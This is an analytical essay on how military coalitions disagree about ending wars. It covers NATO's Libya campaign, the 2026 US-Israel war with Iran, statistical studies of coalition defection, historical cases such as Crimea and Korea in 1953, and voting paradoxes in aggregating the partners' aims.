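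On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy carrying Gaddafi out of Sirte, and rebel fighters captured and killed him. The next day the North Atlantic Council made a provisional decision to end the operation on 31 October. Sirte fell the day Gaddafi died, so the timing fits both the leaders' demand that he go and the Berlin demand that attacks stop.

On 26 October Mustafa Abdul Jalil, the head of Libya's transitional council, asked NATO to stay at least until the end of the year because Gaddafi's supporters were still a threat. Qatar offered to lead a new coalition to help the Libyans after NATO left. Abdul Jalil's fighters had served as the coalition's ground army for seven months, but he had no seat on the body that decided when its aircraft would leave. On 27 October the Security Council voted unanimously to end its authorization for the campaign at midnight on 31 October, and NATO confirmed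 that it would leave then.

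## The United States and Israel in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. NATO had been able to end its Libyan campaign on a chosen day because a single council directed its aircraft, but the United States and Israel each commanded their own forces and could decide separately when to stop. Their opening air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil. Several Gulf states later struck Iran as well, but the main dispute over how the war should end was between the United States and Israel, and it was still going on in early December.

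Much of what outsiders know about this dispute comes from anonymous officials. At least one of them was trying to prevent an Israeli strike when he spoke to reporters, so he had a reason to present Israel as the partner that needed restraining.

### Two speeches on the first day

President Donald Trump announced the war in an eight-minute video, and the Associated Press's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) gives the full text. He promised to destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, "annihilate" its navy, stop the militias it supported from attacking American forces or destabilizing the region, and keep Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. He also offered immunity to Iranian soldiers and police who laid down their weapons. He told the Iranian people, "When we are finished, take over your government."

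Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu released his own statement the same morning. He said the aim was to put "an end to the threat from the Ayatollah regime", according to the translation in the Associated Press' *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). He recalled that during Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, he had called the regime's overthrow a possible outcome but not a goal. This time he promised to create conditions in which Iranians could overthrow their rulers, and said the operation would last as long as necessary.

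The aims in the two speeches were similar enough for a joint war. Both men left the overthrow of the government to the Iranians, so neither had to say what he would do if they did not revolt. But aircraft could destroy most of the targets on Trump's list, and officers could count the results, so he could declare the work finished with the Islamic Republic still in power. Netanyahu had described the regime itself as the threat, which made it much harder for him to do the same.

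### Separate targets

Netanyahu also described a division of labor in his message: Israel was bombing the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij, the forces that keep the regime in power, while Israel and the United States both attacked missile sites.

By the second week of March, American officials were using this division to separate their war from Israel's. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, told Congress that the strike on Khamenei was one of a series of "Israeli operations". He contrasted it with the "scoped and reasonable" American campaign against missiles, drones and the navy. When a reporter asked about Israeli strikes on fuel depots near Tehran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the Israelis, "Where they have different objectives, they have pursued them."

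Separate target lists let the United States and Israel fight without agreeing on how the war should end, much as NATO members could stay out of the bombing in Libya. But Iran could respond to one partner's strikes by retaliating against the other or against the oil trade. By the time Israel began attacking Iran's oil industry, Iran's blockade had pushed oil above $100 a barrel, and Gulf states that relied on American protection could not export their oil and gas. American sources told the Journal that the administration was "not happy" about the attacks and had told Israel not to hit energy sites again without its approval.

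Trump did not oppose bombing such sites in principle. On the day of the complaint, he threatened that if Iran kept the strait closed, he would attack targets whose destruction would make the country almost impossible to rebuild. He may have wanted to keep Iran's infrastructure intact as leverage, and Israel's burning of the depots would have reduced that leverage.

On 9 March, Trump told a reporter that the campaign was "very complete, pretty much". Netanyahu said the next day that Israel was "still active" and hoped to help Iranians overthrow their rulers. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the president would determine the end of "America's involvement", which left open when Israel's would end.

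Unnamed officials from both countries said that Israel had promised to stop its campaign in Iran whenever the Americans stopped, but some White House officials worried that it would want to go on. A person briefed on the operation said that Israel was fighting as if every day were the last. That would make sense if Israel meant to keep its promise and expected the Americans to stop soon, because it would want to hit as much as it could first. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, warned that if Trump hinted at stopping without a diplomatic settlement, Israel might see no reason to stop and Iran would keep using the strait as leverage.

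### A ceasefire without Lebanon

In early April Trump told Americans that their military objectives would be complete "shortly, very shortly", after two or three more weeks of heavy strikes. Air University's *Trump objectives in Iran near completion*, a US military report on the speech, lists as goals Iran's missiles and missile production, its navy and other security infrastructure, and a permanent ban on nuclear weapons. The list leaves out the militias and the overthrow of the government.

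On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. Israel's promise apparently covered only its campaign in Iran. Israel had also been fighting Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, since March, and it launched massive air strikes across Lebanon on the day the ceasefire began. Iran and Pakistan said the ceasefire included Lebanon, while the United States and Israel said it did not. Iran resumed its blockade of the strait. After talks in Islamabad failed on 12 and 13 April, the United States began its own naval blockade of Iran.

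These events are the clearest example in this war of how one partner's fighting can unsettle the other's truce. But Washington agreed with Israel about Lebanon, so Israel was not defying it. Iran also had its own reasons to close the strait again, since the blockade was its best means of pressure before the talks.

Washington then dealt with Lebanon separately. It brokered a ten-day truce between Israel and the Lebanese government on 16 April, and on 21 April it extended the ceasefire with Iran indefinitely. But it could not keep the two fronts separate. On 10 May, the Associated Press reported that Iran had answered an American proposal by insisting that talks focus on permanently ending the war on all fronts. Netanyahu said the same weekend that the war was not over, because Iran's uranium still had to be secured.

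### The June memorandum

The United States kept bombing Iran while negotiating with it. The Associated Press's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026) describes a second round of American air strikes on the night of 10 June, after Trump had warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations. Iran fired back at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. On 17 June, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, electronically signed a memorandum of understanding.

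The White House did not immediately publish the US-Iran memorandum of understanding, but a senior American official read it aloud to reporters. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) warns that its transcript may be slightly inexact. In the transcript, the two countries "and their allies in the current war, by signing this MOU", declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon. Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026) has nearly the same wording. The first point also called for ensuring Lebanon's territorial integrity, while Israeli troops were occupying the south of the country.

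i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time* summarizes the other terms. The main ones were these:

| Provision | Who had to act |
|---|---|
| Military operations end on all fronts | the United States, Iran and their allies |
| The American naval blockade ends within 30 days | the United States |
| Commercial ships pass through the strait for 60 days without fees | Iran |
| Iran can sell oil and use its frozen funds | the United States |
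| Iran gets a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion | the United States, with regional partners |
| The two sides agree on what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, at a minimum diluting it on site | both, with international inspectors |
| The two sides conclude a final deal within 60 days | both |

Only the first provision required non-signatory governments and armed groups to stop fighting. The text described the allies as ending the war "by signing", but only Trump and Pezeshkian signed. Trump could order American forces to stop, but he could only press Israel to do so.

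Iran still held him responsible for Israel's actions. 19min's *Иран обяви победа над САЩ* ("Iran declared victory over the USA", 2026), a Bulgarian report, quotes the Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying that Tehran would treat continued Israeli attacks on Lebanon as a breach of the other side's commitments. Iran had a similar difficulty, since it was negotiating for Hezbollah and its other allies. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026), from the opposition outlet Iran International, describes a message attributed to the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. According to the message, he had authorized the deal despite reservations, after receiving assurances that it would protect the "Resistance Front", Iran's name for those allies.

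The memorandum left Israel further from its February aims. The United States promised to help rebuild Iran and not to interfere in its internal affairs, less than four months after Trump had told Iranians to take over their government. The uranium that Netanyahu wanted to secure could stay in Iran in diluted form, and the two sides left further enrichment to be settled in the final deal.

Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, called the agreement proof of American failure. He had some grounds, because Washington was making concessions to reopen a strait that had been open before the war. But he also needed a victory to show his critics at home. Turani reports that militants in Tehran and Mashhad were chanting death threats against him and the foreign minister for negotiating at all. The American side could point to the prospect of open shipping and to Iran's pledge not to build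 nuclear weapons, which it had made many times before.

Israel does not appear to have caused the memorandum's collapse. The known trigger was a dispute between the United States and Iran over the strait, an issue the memorandum had left for further talks. After another flare-up, the two countries agreed on 28 June to resume the ceasefire, but in July Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait and the United States bombed Iran again. The Revolutionary Guards said they had fired at American military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait. On 8 July, Trump said the deal "is over", according to a CNN report in Ammon News' *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran 'is over'* (2026).

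In November Trump distanced himself from the agreement, which Vice President JD Vance had helped negotiate. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says JD Vance-Negotiated Iran Deal Was a 'Waste of Time'* quotes what he told Fox News about the memorandum on the 18th: "I didn't like doing it, but I listened to people." He added that it had not been a mistake, because the talks had taught his officials that they could not trust the Iranians. Trump had defended the deal when he signed it, so his claim to have disliked it from the start may partly reflect hindsight.

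### One negotiator and two air forces

The United States negotiated with Iran, and any settlement would also affect Israel. Israel had no vote on the terms, but it could affect how much Iran was willing to concede in exchange for them.

Suppose, using invented numbers on the 100-point scale, that the enemy would lose 60 points by fighting on against both partners, 25 of them from the second partner's attacks. The enemy would concede up to 60 for peace with both. If it makes peace with the first partner and the second keeps attacking, it still loses the 25, so it should concede no more than 35. If it is unsure and believes the second partner will stop with probability *q*, its limit is 35 + 25*q*. A first partner that needs at least 50 can get a deal only if *q* is 60 percent or higher.

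The second partner can lower *q* by bombing during the talks, even if the bombs do little damage. In 1953, South Korea could also obstruct an armistice that its ally was negotiating. Iran's insistence on "all fronts" makes sense in these terms, because Iran was asking Washington to guarantee that Israel would stop as well.

The second partner's attacks can also help the negotiator. In the example, the enemy will concede 25 points more for a peace that stops the attacks, so the more damage Israel could do, the more Washington could ask for in return for restraining it. Washington gains from this only if the enemy believes that Washington can restrain Israel. In April Washington was arguing that Lebanon lay outside the ceasefire, and by June it had put Lebanon in the first point of the memorandum.

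### The strike that Israel did not launch

Washington's best means of restraining Israel was its help with defense. Magdy and Madhani (2026) reported in *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (Associated Press, 1 December) that Netanyahu had spent weeks seeking Trump's approval for a new attack. According to a regional diplomat, he offered to carry it out alone but asked the United States to help protect Israel from Iran's response. Officials in Washington resisted. A regional security official said Israel had been "a step away" from striking.

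Netanyahu's office called the report "fake news", according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected*. The two main sources were an unnamed diplomat, who had only been briefed on the efforts to stop the strike, and an unnamed security official, who had taken part in them. Still, Trump said publicly that he had given no green light, and that "you have to find out who the government is" before attacking Iran. Netanyahu had lost his majority in the October election and was running a caretaker government.

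Avigdor Liberman, a former Israeli defense minister and an opponent of Netanyahu, also described Israel's dependence on Washington openly. He told reporters that if Trump decided to attack, Israel would join "whether we want to or not", and that if Trump refused, Israel would have to sit quietly. The Times of Israel's *Trump says he doesn’t support an Israeli strike on Iran* reports that Liberman expected to become defense minister again in a new government. Opposition politicians benefit from making a prime minister look weak, but this statement would also limit Liberman if he took the job.

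Israel has its own air force and could attack first and ask for help afterwards, so Liberman overstated Washington's control. Trump would then have to choose between defending Israel and letting Iranian missiles through, and he could hardly promise in advance to do nothing. A senior White House source told The Times of Israel that some officials suspected Netanyahu of trying to "manipulate" Trump into approving a strike. They compared it to Israel's 2025 attack on Hamas leaders in Qatar, saying Netanyahu had been deliberately vague beforehand so that Trump would not veto it.

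By early December no general ceasefire was in force. Iran and the United States were trading strikes and blockading each other's shipping, but large-scale bombing had not resumed. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278* reports that Iran claimed to have hit two more tankers on 2 December and threatened to attack infrastructure across the region if anyone bombed its own.

*Netanyahu pushing Trump to approve military op* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports remarks at Harvard by Jonathan Swan of The New York Times, who had spoken to senior American officials who had seen the Israeli proposals. Trump had not decided whether to resume the war, and people who spoke with him told Swan that on some days he seemed equally likely to go either way. The most aggressive proposal would destroy Iran's energy system and other civilian infrastructure, and Swan said that thousands of civilians would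 die. It would aim to leave Iran unable to rebuild for a long time, a goal that goes well beyond its nuclear program. Vance opposed another round of fighting, other advisers wanted Trump to finish the job, and American forces were running low on some missiles.

### How much did the elections matter?

Israel voted on 27 October and the United States on 3 November, and each leader had reason to consider how the war would affect the vote. Early polls gave them opposite incentives. An early March survey by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cited by the Journal, found that 82 percent of Israelis supported the war, while several American polls found that only a minority of Americans did.

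Netanyahu's motive for more fighting looks strongest after he lost the election. His bloc won 53 of the 120 seats, according to Infokava's *Netanyahu backed off striking Iran after failing to get Trump's support*, and his main rival, the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot, was trying to form a government. Magdy and Madhani judged that another round of fighting could help Netanyahu form an emergency government and stay in office. Axios reported that Netanyahu had told Eisenkot he would step down only after he "finishes the job" in Iran, but Netanyahu's office called accounts of that conversation totally false.

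He wanted to defeat Iran long before this election and had pressed for American military action for decades. His country is also far more exposed than the United States. An Iranian ballistic missile can reach Israel in about nine minutes, but none can reach the American mainland. This difference in stakes would give any Israeli government a higher reservation point, at least while it could count on American help.

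Eisenkot's position indicates that the election explains Netanyahu's hurry better than it explains Israel's aims. Trump said after a phone call on 1 December that Eisenkot's views on Iran were "very similar" to Netanyahu's, and that both thought Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. But Eisenkot opposed an immediate attack, and reportedly told Netanyahu that he would not support a strike that Israel had not coordinated with the United States.

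The evidence that the American election shaped Trump's decisions is mixed. If he had been working to that deadline, he should have accepted less as November approached. The June memorandum fits that pattern, and some of his advisers had been urging him since March to find an exit before oil prices caused a political backlash. But he abandoned the agreement four months before the vote, and the strikes and a blockade were still going on when Americans went to the polls. *Trump says Vance 'doing a very good job'*, an article in the conservative outlet Human Events, reports that before the vote he spoke of a possible "little Epic Fury" afterwards, using the American code name for the war. He may have been postponing the fighting rather than trying to end it.

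Democrats won both houses of Congress. "The reason we lost is the war," Vance wrote, and Trump said he did not disagree. In the AP Voter Poll, as IBTimes UK reports it, about six in ten voters opposed the military action, but only about a third called it crucial to their vote, and more cared about living costs and corruption. The war had raised fuel prices, however, so some of the anger about living costs was probably also about the war.

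The U.S. and Israeli elections were both more than seven months away when Trump called the war nearly complete and Netanyahu said that Israel was still active. Both leaders knew the votes were coming, but Iran had already given them different reasons to stop or continue by closing the strait and surviving the loss of its supreme leader. After his party's defeat, Trump still told Fox News that he would "finish it off", but he refused to let a caretaker Israeli government choose the date.

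## What the wars have in common, and what the statistics show

In each of the five wars, one partner was ready to stop before another, or its allies feared that it was.

| War | Who wanted to stop first | Who could leave | What held the partners together | How they settled the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1918 | Wilson, who opened talks with Germany alone | The United States | Britain and France needed American money and troops | All accepted one set of terms, with a British reservation about the seas |
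| Second World War, 1942–43 | Nobody openly, though Stalin may have explored a deal | The Soviet Union, if Hitler had made it an acceptable offer | Fear of Germany and the demand for unconditional surrender | The Western partners promised a landing in May 1944, and Stalin a matching offensive |
| Iraq, 1991 | Italy, which favored a compromise before the ground war | Any partner, but the United States could have fought on without most of them | A narrow aim and published terms | Washington decided when to stop |
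| Libya, 2011 | Italy, briefly | Any member, though only eight were bombing | Freedom to stay out of the fighting | Gaddafi's death ended the argument |
| Iran, 2026 | The United States | The United States, whose help Israel could not replace | American help with Israel's defense | Still unsettled in early December |

Partners gained much from being able to leave, but they seldom left. Russia left the First World War coalition when its new Bolshevik government made peace with Germany in March 1918, but that was months before the armistice dispute. The American ceasefire with Iran in April 2026 came close to a separate peace, since Israel kept attacking Iran's ally in Lebanon.

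Five well-known quarrels are a poor guide to how often coalitions break up, because coalitions whose partners agree about the ending get little attention. Statistics on more wars help correct this bias.

### When partners leave

In *Exiting the Coalition* (2016), Alex Weisiger studied when states abandon their partners during a war. The best-known explanations of why alliances dissolve deal with peacetime, but he expected battlefield events to matter a great deal.

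To test this, he tracked battle deaths and the number of troops each partner had on each front over the course of a war. A partner could therefore count as fighting alone in one period and beside its allies in the next.

States fighting alone were more likely to leave than those on a common front. Even a small risk for each partner adds up in a large coalition. If ten partners each had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of leaving within a year and decided independently, the chance of losing at least one would be about 40 percent.

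Weisiger found that states were also more likely to abandon their partners when the coalition had fared worse in recent fighting. The bargaining account would predict this, since a partner that expects less from fighting on will accept a worse settlement. A partner may also hurry to leave because it expects the others to leave and doesn't want to face the enemy alone. Germany's allies behaved this way in the autumn of 1918, when Bulgaria, the Ottoman Empire and Austria-Hungary signed armistices within about five weeks. Germany followed eight days after the last of them.

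The effect of written pledges against a separate peace, like those of 1941 and 1942, is hard to judge from data of this kind. Governments ask for them when they distrust one another, as Stalin did after Hess landed in Scotland. If such pledges are most common in the coalitions most likely to split, they could restrain governments and still seem to have little effect.

### Why the enemy chooses a partner with its own front

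Weisiger explains the effect of separate fronts with wedge strategies, in which an enemy offers its limited concessions to the partner whose departure would help it most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one partner would need concessions worth 12 points to leave. If that partner holds a front of its own, its exit lets the enemy move a whole army elsewhere, which is worth 20 points to the enemy, so the two can make a deal between 12 and 20. If the partner shares a front with others, the enemy must still keep most of its troops there and gains only 5 points from the exit, too little to justify offering the 12 the partner needs.

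Russia's exit fits this well, because Germany used the troops it freed in the east for its spring 1918 offensive in France. Leaving is also harder in practice for a partner on a common front, because its soldiers may depend on an ally's guns or railroads, and their departure would leave a gap in the line beside allied troops.

An enemy sometimes chooses which coalition partner to approach based on the partner's terms rather than geography. In October 1918 Germany wrote to Wilson because he had published the mildest terms, although his army was on the same front as the French and British.

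A partner can also leave a common front while its side is winning. *Successful Military Coalitions* (Morey 2018) gives the war of Italian unification in 1859 as one example. France ended the war before its partner Piedmont had achieved all its goals, because a strong Italy might threaten French interests. Both of Weisiger's warning signs were missing, and neither troop positions nor battle deaths would have revealed France's concern about what would follow the war.

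### Did the front cause the exit?

The selection problem is that states do not end up on separate fronts by chance. A government with doubts about its partners may insist on fighting by itself, or its partners may send it to a minor theater because they doubt its loyalty. In either case the doubts would have led to the separate front, so putting such a partner in the middle of a common front would not make it stay.

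Weisiger's records partly answer this because they change over the course of a war. A lasting difference in loyalty between two states cannot by itself explain why the same state becomes more likely to leave when its position changes or the war turns against it. Geography also helps answer it. Russia fought on the eastern front in both world wars because that was where it met Germany, whatever its government thought of the British. But the records cannot rule out that a government first loses interest in the war, then pulls its troops back to a separate front and makes peace. That loss of interest may therefore explain part of the link between separate fronts and early exits.

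A second kind of selection affects any study of past coalitions, because governments avoid partners they expect to desert. The exit rate among states that did fight together is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government had to take any ally it could find.

### New leaders, elections and Iraq

A change of leader can lead a country to leave a coalition even when nothing has changed at the front. Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015), in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*, examined 143 troop contributions by 62 states to 43 coalition operations. They excluded each operation's lead state because it has stronger reasons to stay until the end. They found 19 defections, counting an early departure as a defection only if there was evidence of a disagreement with the lead state.

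A country that changed leaders during an operation was more likely to leave early, by an average of about 10 percent (apparently percentage points). Pilster and colleagues give several reasons. The new leader may never have believed in the operation. He did not make the original decision and has no need to defend it, so he may read bad reports more honestly. He also owes less to the domestic groups and foreign governments that supported his predecessor's choice. If his country is unstable, he may need the troops at home.

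The effect of regime type is less clear. In the two simplest models, democracies and other states did not differ reliably. In the fullest model, democracies were much less likely to defect, but the difference almost vanished for states that held a national election during the operation. The data include only 19 defections, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Only two democracies changed their governing coalition and then withdrew: Ireland from Cyprus after 1973 and Italy from Lebanon after 1983. Many of these operations were also unlike the wars in the table. Some were neutral peacekeeping missions, which countries were more likely to abandon than operations that took a side.

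Mello's *Paths towards Coalition Defection*, a study of democracies that withdrew from Iraq after 2003, argues that comparing regime types does not explain when a democracy becomes unreliable. Spain is the best-known example. José Zapatero won the March 2004 election after promising to bring the troops home, and in April he announced an immediate withdrawal. Spain's 1,300 soldiers were home less than two months after the election.

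New leaders mattered less in Iraq as a whole than Spain's exit suggests. According to Pilster and colleagues' summary, Tago's earlier study of the withdrawals of 2003 to 2006 found that a change of leader did not by itself make withdrawal more likely, but that countries more often ended their commitments in months when they held elections. An incumbent can bring troops home before an election to avoid losing it.

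A count of exits also misses governments that stay and do less. *Varieties of defection strategies from multinational military coalitions* uses the Iraq war to argue that defection is usually a way of reducing risk, which leaves other partners to fill the gaps. A coalition can therefore become much weaker without losing any members. Pilster and colleagues allow for some of this. They would count France as having defected in Afghanistan when it ordered its remaining troops to stop fighting, even though they were still in the country.

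### Command and victory

Coalitions whose members hand more control of their forces to a common command win more often. Morey tested this on interstate wars since 1816, sorting coalitions by how they organized command:

- **Independent commands.** The partners agree on a plan, and each carries out its part under its own generals. The Arab states fought Israel this way in 1948, and their plan broke down before the fighting began.
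- **Joint command.** A committee of commanders directs the war together. Morey puts the 1991 coalition here, because Norman Schwarzkopf shared command with a Saudi general so that most Arab troops would not serve under an American.
- **Unified command.** One person can send orders to every national force, as Eisenhower could in Europe.

The study is about winning rather than leaving, but if a single commander improves a coalition's results, he should also reduce the risk that a partner leaves because the war is going badly. Troops under one commander will usually share a front as well. The effect of the command structure is hard to isolate because governments often give up control only in an emergency. France and Britain refused to do so until the German offensive of 1918 nearly separated their armies, and by the time Foch led their counterattack, the Americans were arriving in large numbers.

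Member governments decide when a coalition stops fighting, including under a unified command. Morey notes that they keep control of the coalition's goals even when they surrender control of operations. Foch, for example, could coordinate three armies but could not settle the disagreement between Wilson and Lloyd George over freedom of the seas.

### Longer crises

Bargaining with several governments takes time, because the partners have to agree on a position among themselves while their opponent tries to work out what each of them wants and which view will prevail. In *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, Chiba and Johnson estimated how much time, using 255 international crises between 1946 and 2001, 54 of which involved a coalition. They studied crises rather than wars, meaning periods in which governments saw a threat to their basic values and a heightened risk of fighting. Many of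 these crises ended peacefully.

Crises with a coalition lasted 241 days on average, compared with 120 days for those without one. But governments may seek partners for the hardest disputes, or partners may join only the easy ones. To separate this selection from the effect of the coalition itself, Chiba and Johnson modeled coalition formation and crisis length together. They used the number of neighboring states to help predict whether a coalition would form, reasoning that having more neighbors makes partners easier to find but does not in itself lengthen crises. They concluded that coalitions tend to form in crises that would otherwise have been short, and that having one adds about 284 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 163 to 488.

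The finding that coalitions prolong crises is more convincing than the estimate of 284 extra days. The model predicts that a typical crisis without a coalition would last 12 days, a tenth of the observed average for such crises. A crowded region could also make a crisis harder to settle in ways unrelated to coalitions. The 284 days should not be added to the expected length of a war, because defeats and losses give partners reasons to settle that they lack in a standoff. Wolford describes multilateral wars as among the longest and bloodiest, but large wars attract more participants, so this is weak evidence that coalitions prolong wars.

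### France ends the Crimean War

In the Crimean War, a partner got its way by threatening to leave. Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire against Russia in March 1854. The next month they promised to consult each other before accepting any Russian offer. By September 1855 they had captured Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in the Crimea, after a siege of nearly a year.

The French emperor, Napoleon III, now wanted peace. He had gone to war partly for prestige, and his troops had captured the fort that decided the siege, while a British attack on another fort had failed. The French public was also tired of the war. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wanted to weaken Russia further with another campaign in 1856, including a naval attack in the Baltic.

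That autumn France worked out peace terms with neutral Austria and presented them to London. Napoleon suggested that if the war went on, it would have to be for larger aims such as the restoration of Poland, which Britain did not want to fight for. Palmerston talked of continuing with only the Ottomans, but France had a much larger army than Britain, and Britain had little prospect of beating Russia on land without French help. Britain obtained some changes to the terms and agreed to them. Austria sent them to Russia as an ultimatum in December, and Russia accepted in January 1856. The partners signed a peace treaty with Russia in Paris on 30 March.

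France's promise to consult did not prevent any of this. Weisiger's risk factors would not have predicted it either, since the two armies had fought side by side and were winning. France and Britain made peace together, so there was no early exit to count. When a threat to leave succeeds, the partner doesn't have to leave, so the exit rate understates how much influence partners gain from being able to. House's threat in 1918 also worked without being carried out.

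In *Speaking with one voice*, Min (2022) studied the Crimean partners closely and analyzed two centuries of interstate wars. He found that a coalition's readiness to negotiate depended on both how the fighting was going and how evenly its members shared the military effort. The Crimean coalition was more evenly balanced than the median coalition, which scores 0.66 on an index where 1 means that a single member supplies everything. A threat to leave is far more frightening from a partner that provides half of an army than from one that provides a twentieth, as Norway's quiet departure from the Libyan campaign also suggests.

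### Rhee frees the prisoners

In 1953, South Korea could not win the Korean War without the United States, but it could stop the Americans from making peace. By that June, American negotiators had been talking to China and North Korea for almost two years. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed an armistice because he wanted to unify Korea and feared that the Americans would go home and leave him facing Chinese troops across a ceasefire line. His army held much of the front, but it served in the United Nations forces, and Min notes that the United States had full operational control of them.

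President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to Rhee on 6 June offering to negotiate a defense treaty once there was an armistice. Two days later the negotiators resolved their last major dispute, over prisoners who did not want to return home. They agreed that those prisoners would go into neutral custody while their governments tried to persuade them to return. On 18 June, on Rhee's orders, South Korean guards let about 27,000 of them escape.

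China and North Korea asked whether the United States could control its partner, and whether an armistice would bind South Korea. They suspended the talks and in July launched a large attack, mainly on South Korean divisions. American officers had a secret plan to remove Rhee from power if necessary. Eisenhower instead sent an envoy, Walter Robertson, to negotiate with him, and after two weeks Rhee promised not to obstruct the armistice. In return he obtained the treaty, economic aid and help in expanding his army. The fighting stopped on 27 July. South Korea never signed the armistice, and it signed the defense treaty with the United States on 1 October.

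The treaty was an efficient side payment because it was worth more to Rhee than what the Americans gave up to provide it. Suppose the weaker partner values an armistice at 40, because it expects the enemy to attack again, and will accept nothing below 50. The stronger partner could hand over 10 points' worth of money. A defense treaty would directly address the fear of another attack, and might raise the value of the armistice to 55 with the stronger partner giving up 5, since it never has to carry out a promise that deters an attack.

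Giving a partner concessions to stop obstructing teaches it, and the other partners, that obstruction works. How far this happened in Korea is unclear, because Eisenhower had offered the treaty before Rhee freed any prisoners. Freeing them may have gained Rhee only firmer promises and more aid. It also led to the deaths of South Korean soldiers in the July attack.

Neither the French threat nor Rhee's sabotage would count as an exit, but new leaders may have helped end the war in Korea. Pilster and colleagues cite Elizabeth Stanley's work on how leadership changes contributed to the end of that war. Eisenhower replaced Harry Truman in January 1953, and Stalin, who had backed the other side, died in March.

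### The five wars against the statistics

The armistice of 1918 fits Weisiger's results best. Britain, France and the United States shared a front and were winning, and none of them left the coalition. Germany's allies were losing on separate fronts to the south and east, and they made peace before Germany did.

In the summer of 1942, the Soviet Union had both of the main risk factors, as it was fighting almost alone on its front and losing ground. Weisiger's results would make it a likely candidate to leave, but they describe a tendency, and one state that stayed does not refute them. The most likely reason it stayed is that Hitler refused to make an offer, which Weisiger's troop and casualty figures would not capture. Both studies would predict Italy's exit from the losing side in 1943, because the war was going badly and a new leader had replaced Mussolini.

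The 1991 coalition also held together, but that is not strong support because the war lasted only six weeks. Even partners that would have deserted in a long war had little time to do so, and almost any theory would have predicted much the same loyalty.

In Libya, whether a country left the coalition early depends on the definition. Norway withdrew its fighters almost three months before the mission closed, which would ordinarily count as leaving early. But its air force was exhausted and it had no quarrel with the leading states, so Pilster and colleagues would probably not count it. Germany is harder to classify because it pulled its ships out of NATO's command but stayed in the alliance that ran the war.

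The Iran war fits the pattern least well. When the United States first sought a way out, it was the stronger partner, had suffered far less damage at home than Israel, and had destroyed many of its targets. Much of the pressure on it came from the price of oil, which records of battle deaths do not measure. It was also the kind of lead state that Pilster and colleagues excluded because such states usually want to fight until they achieve their aims. The doubtful partner in their data is a small contributor that can go home while the war continues. In 2026 Israel relied on American interceptors and aircraft, so it would have faced a much worse war if the United States had stopped fighting.

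## Rules for combining the partners' demands

In the wars described so far, partners settled their disputes about the ending through threats, promises and side payments. A shared planner would need an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns the partners' preferences into one choice. Suppose the planner must choose one of three endings for partners A, B and C. Assume for now that the partners report their values honestly and agree about what each ending would bring.

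| Ending | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Limited victory | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Remove the enemy government | 10 | 50 | 100 |

A is far from the fighting and wants to go home. B wants a lost province back, and a limited victory would return it. C borders the enemy.

C ranks the middle ending, a limited victory, last because it would leave C beside an enemy that had lost a province, wanted revenge and still had its missiles. If the war stopped now, the enemy would have less to avenge, and if its government fell, the threat might end.

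The Gulf states had a similar worry in 2026. They had lobbied hard against attacking Iran, but *Trump’s Gulf allies push to have their concerns addressed before Iran war* (Salem and Anderson, 2026) reported in March that they now feared a quick exit would leave them worse off than before the war. *Gulf states eye settlement that curbs Iran’s threats beyond a ceasefire* (The National, 2026) described their fear of an "injured beast" on the region's doorstep. After Washington and Tehran reached their deal in June, *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts thought Iran had come out politically emboldened.

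Being the enemy's neighbor does not determine how a partner ranks the endings, though. According to Reuters' *Gulf states tell US ending the war is not enough*, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain said they were ready to absorb an escalation, while Qatar, Oman and Kuwait privately pushed for a swift end. C's ranking makes sense only if C expects a limited victory to anger the enemy more than weaken it.

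### Majority voting

The planner could let the partners vote on the endings two at a time:

- Stopping now beats limited victory, because A and C prefer it.
- Limited victory beats removal, because A and B prefer it.
- Removal beats stopping now, because B and C prefer it.

The votes form a cycle. Whichever ending the planner chose, two of the three governments would prefer the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same pattern of rankings to explain this "paradox of voting", which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785.

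If the partners vote between two endings and then between the winner and the third, the ending left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if they first vote between stopping now and limited victory, the final result is removal. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose how the war ends.

The cycle depends on C's dislike of the middle ending. Preferences are single-peaked if the endings can be put in a line so that each partner has a favorite and likes the others less the farther they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never cycles, and the median voter's favorite wins. No such line exists here, because the ending in the middle could not be any partner's last choice, and each of these endings is some partner's last choice.

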